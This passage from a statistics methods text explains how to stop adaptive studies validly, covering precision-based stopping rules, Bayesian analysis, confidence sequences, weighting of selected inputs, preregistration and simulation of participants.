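Stopping based on precision is safer, because it doesn't depend on which explanation is ahead. Gautheron and colleagues describe two such rules. The first, which they used in their live experiment, is to stop when the expected information gain from the next answer falls below a threshold. For a single normally distributed unknown, their threshold of 0.04 nats means stopping when the next answer would shrink the standard deviation by less than about 4%. This rule can stop too early if several questions would be informative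 together but none would be alone. The second rule is to continue until the uncertainty falls below a chosen level. With right-or-wrong answers, this rule also needs a minimum number of judgements, because ten correct answers in a row can make the usual standard error zero.

*Bayesian analysis* gives a posterior that depends on the answers and not on why the researcher stopped. This solves the problem of interpreting a study that ended early, if the prior and the response model are right, but it doesn't by itself limit false positives. With a flat prior and normally distributed data, stopping when either explanation has a 97.5% probability of being better is equivalent to stopping at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided test, so checking the results five times again gives a 14% false positive rate.

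A prior that gives half its probability to "no difference" offers more protection. If there is no difference and the model is right, the chance that the posterior odds against "no difference" ever reach 19 to 1 is at most 1 in 19.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each answer, constructed so that all of them contain the true value with a probability of at least 95%. The researcher can look as often as they like and stop for any reason. For the average of independent yes/no answers on randomly drawn inputs, one such sequence extends on either side of the observed average by

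$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2(n\rho^2+1)}{n^2\rho^2}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{n\rho^2+1}}{0.05}},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers so far and $\rho$ is a number fixed in advance. If the researcher sets $\rho^2 = 8/120$ to make the interval narrow at around 120 answers, it extends about 14 points each way at that stage. An ordinary interval for a fixed sample of 120 extends at most 9 points. Reaching the same width with the sequence would take more than twice as many judgements.

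Confidence sequences don't correct for selected inputs, so the researcher has to weight the answers first. The weights $v_m$ are unsuitable for open-ended studies, because they contain the final number of judgements $M$, and the proof that they remove bias requires $M$ to be fixed in advance. The researcher can instead use the single-step estimates $a_m$, which don't contain $M$. Large weights widen the intervals. If weighted answers can range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the simple formula above gives intervals five times as wide, though formulas that use the observed variance can give narrower ones.

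*Preregistration* means publishing the plan before collecting data. For an adaptive study, the plan has to include the pool, the response model, the selection and stopping rules, and the code that carries them out. This prevents the researcher from changing the rule or the analysis after seeing the answers. But a preregistered rule can still be invalid. For example, testing five times at the 5% level produces false positives 14% of the time, even if the plan was preregistered. The plan could instead require a $p$-value below about 0.016 at each test, which brings the overall rate back to 5%.

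A complete plan also lets the researcher run the whole study on simulated participants and count the errors before paying anyone. If the simulated participants all follow the assumed response model, the simulation will miss the failures described above. It should also include participants who learn, tire or hold beliefs the model leaves out, such as those who think only of the subway.
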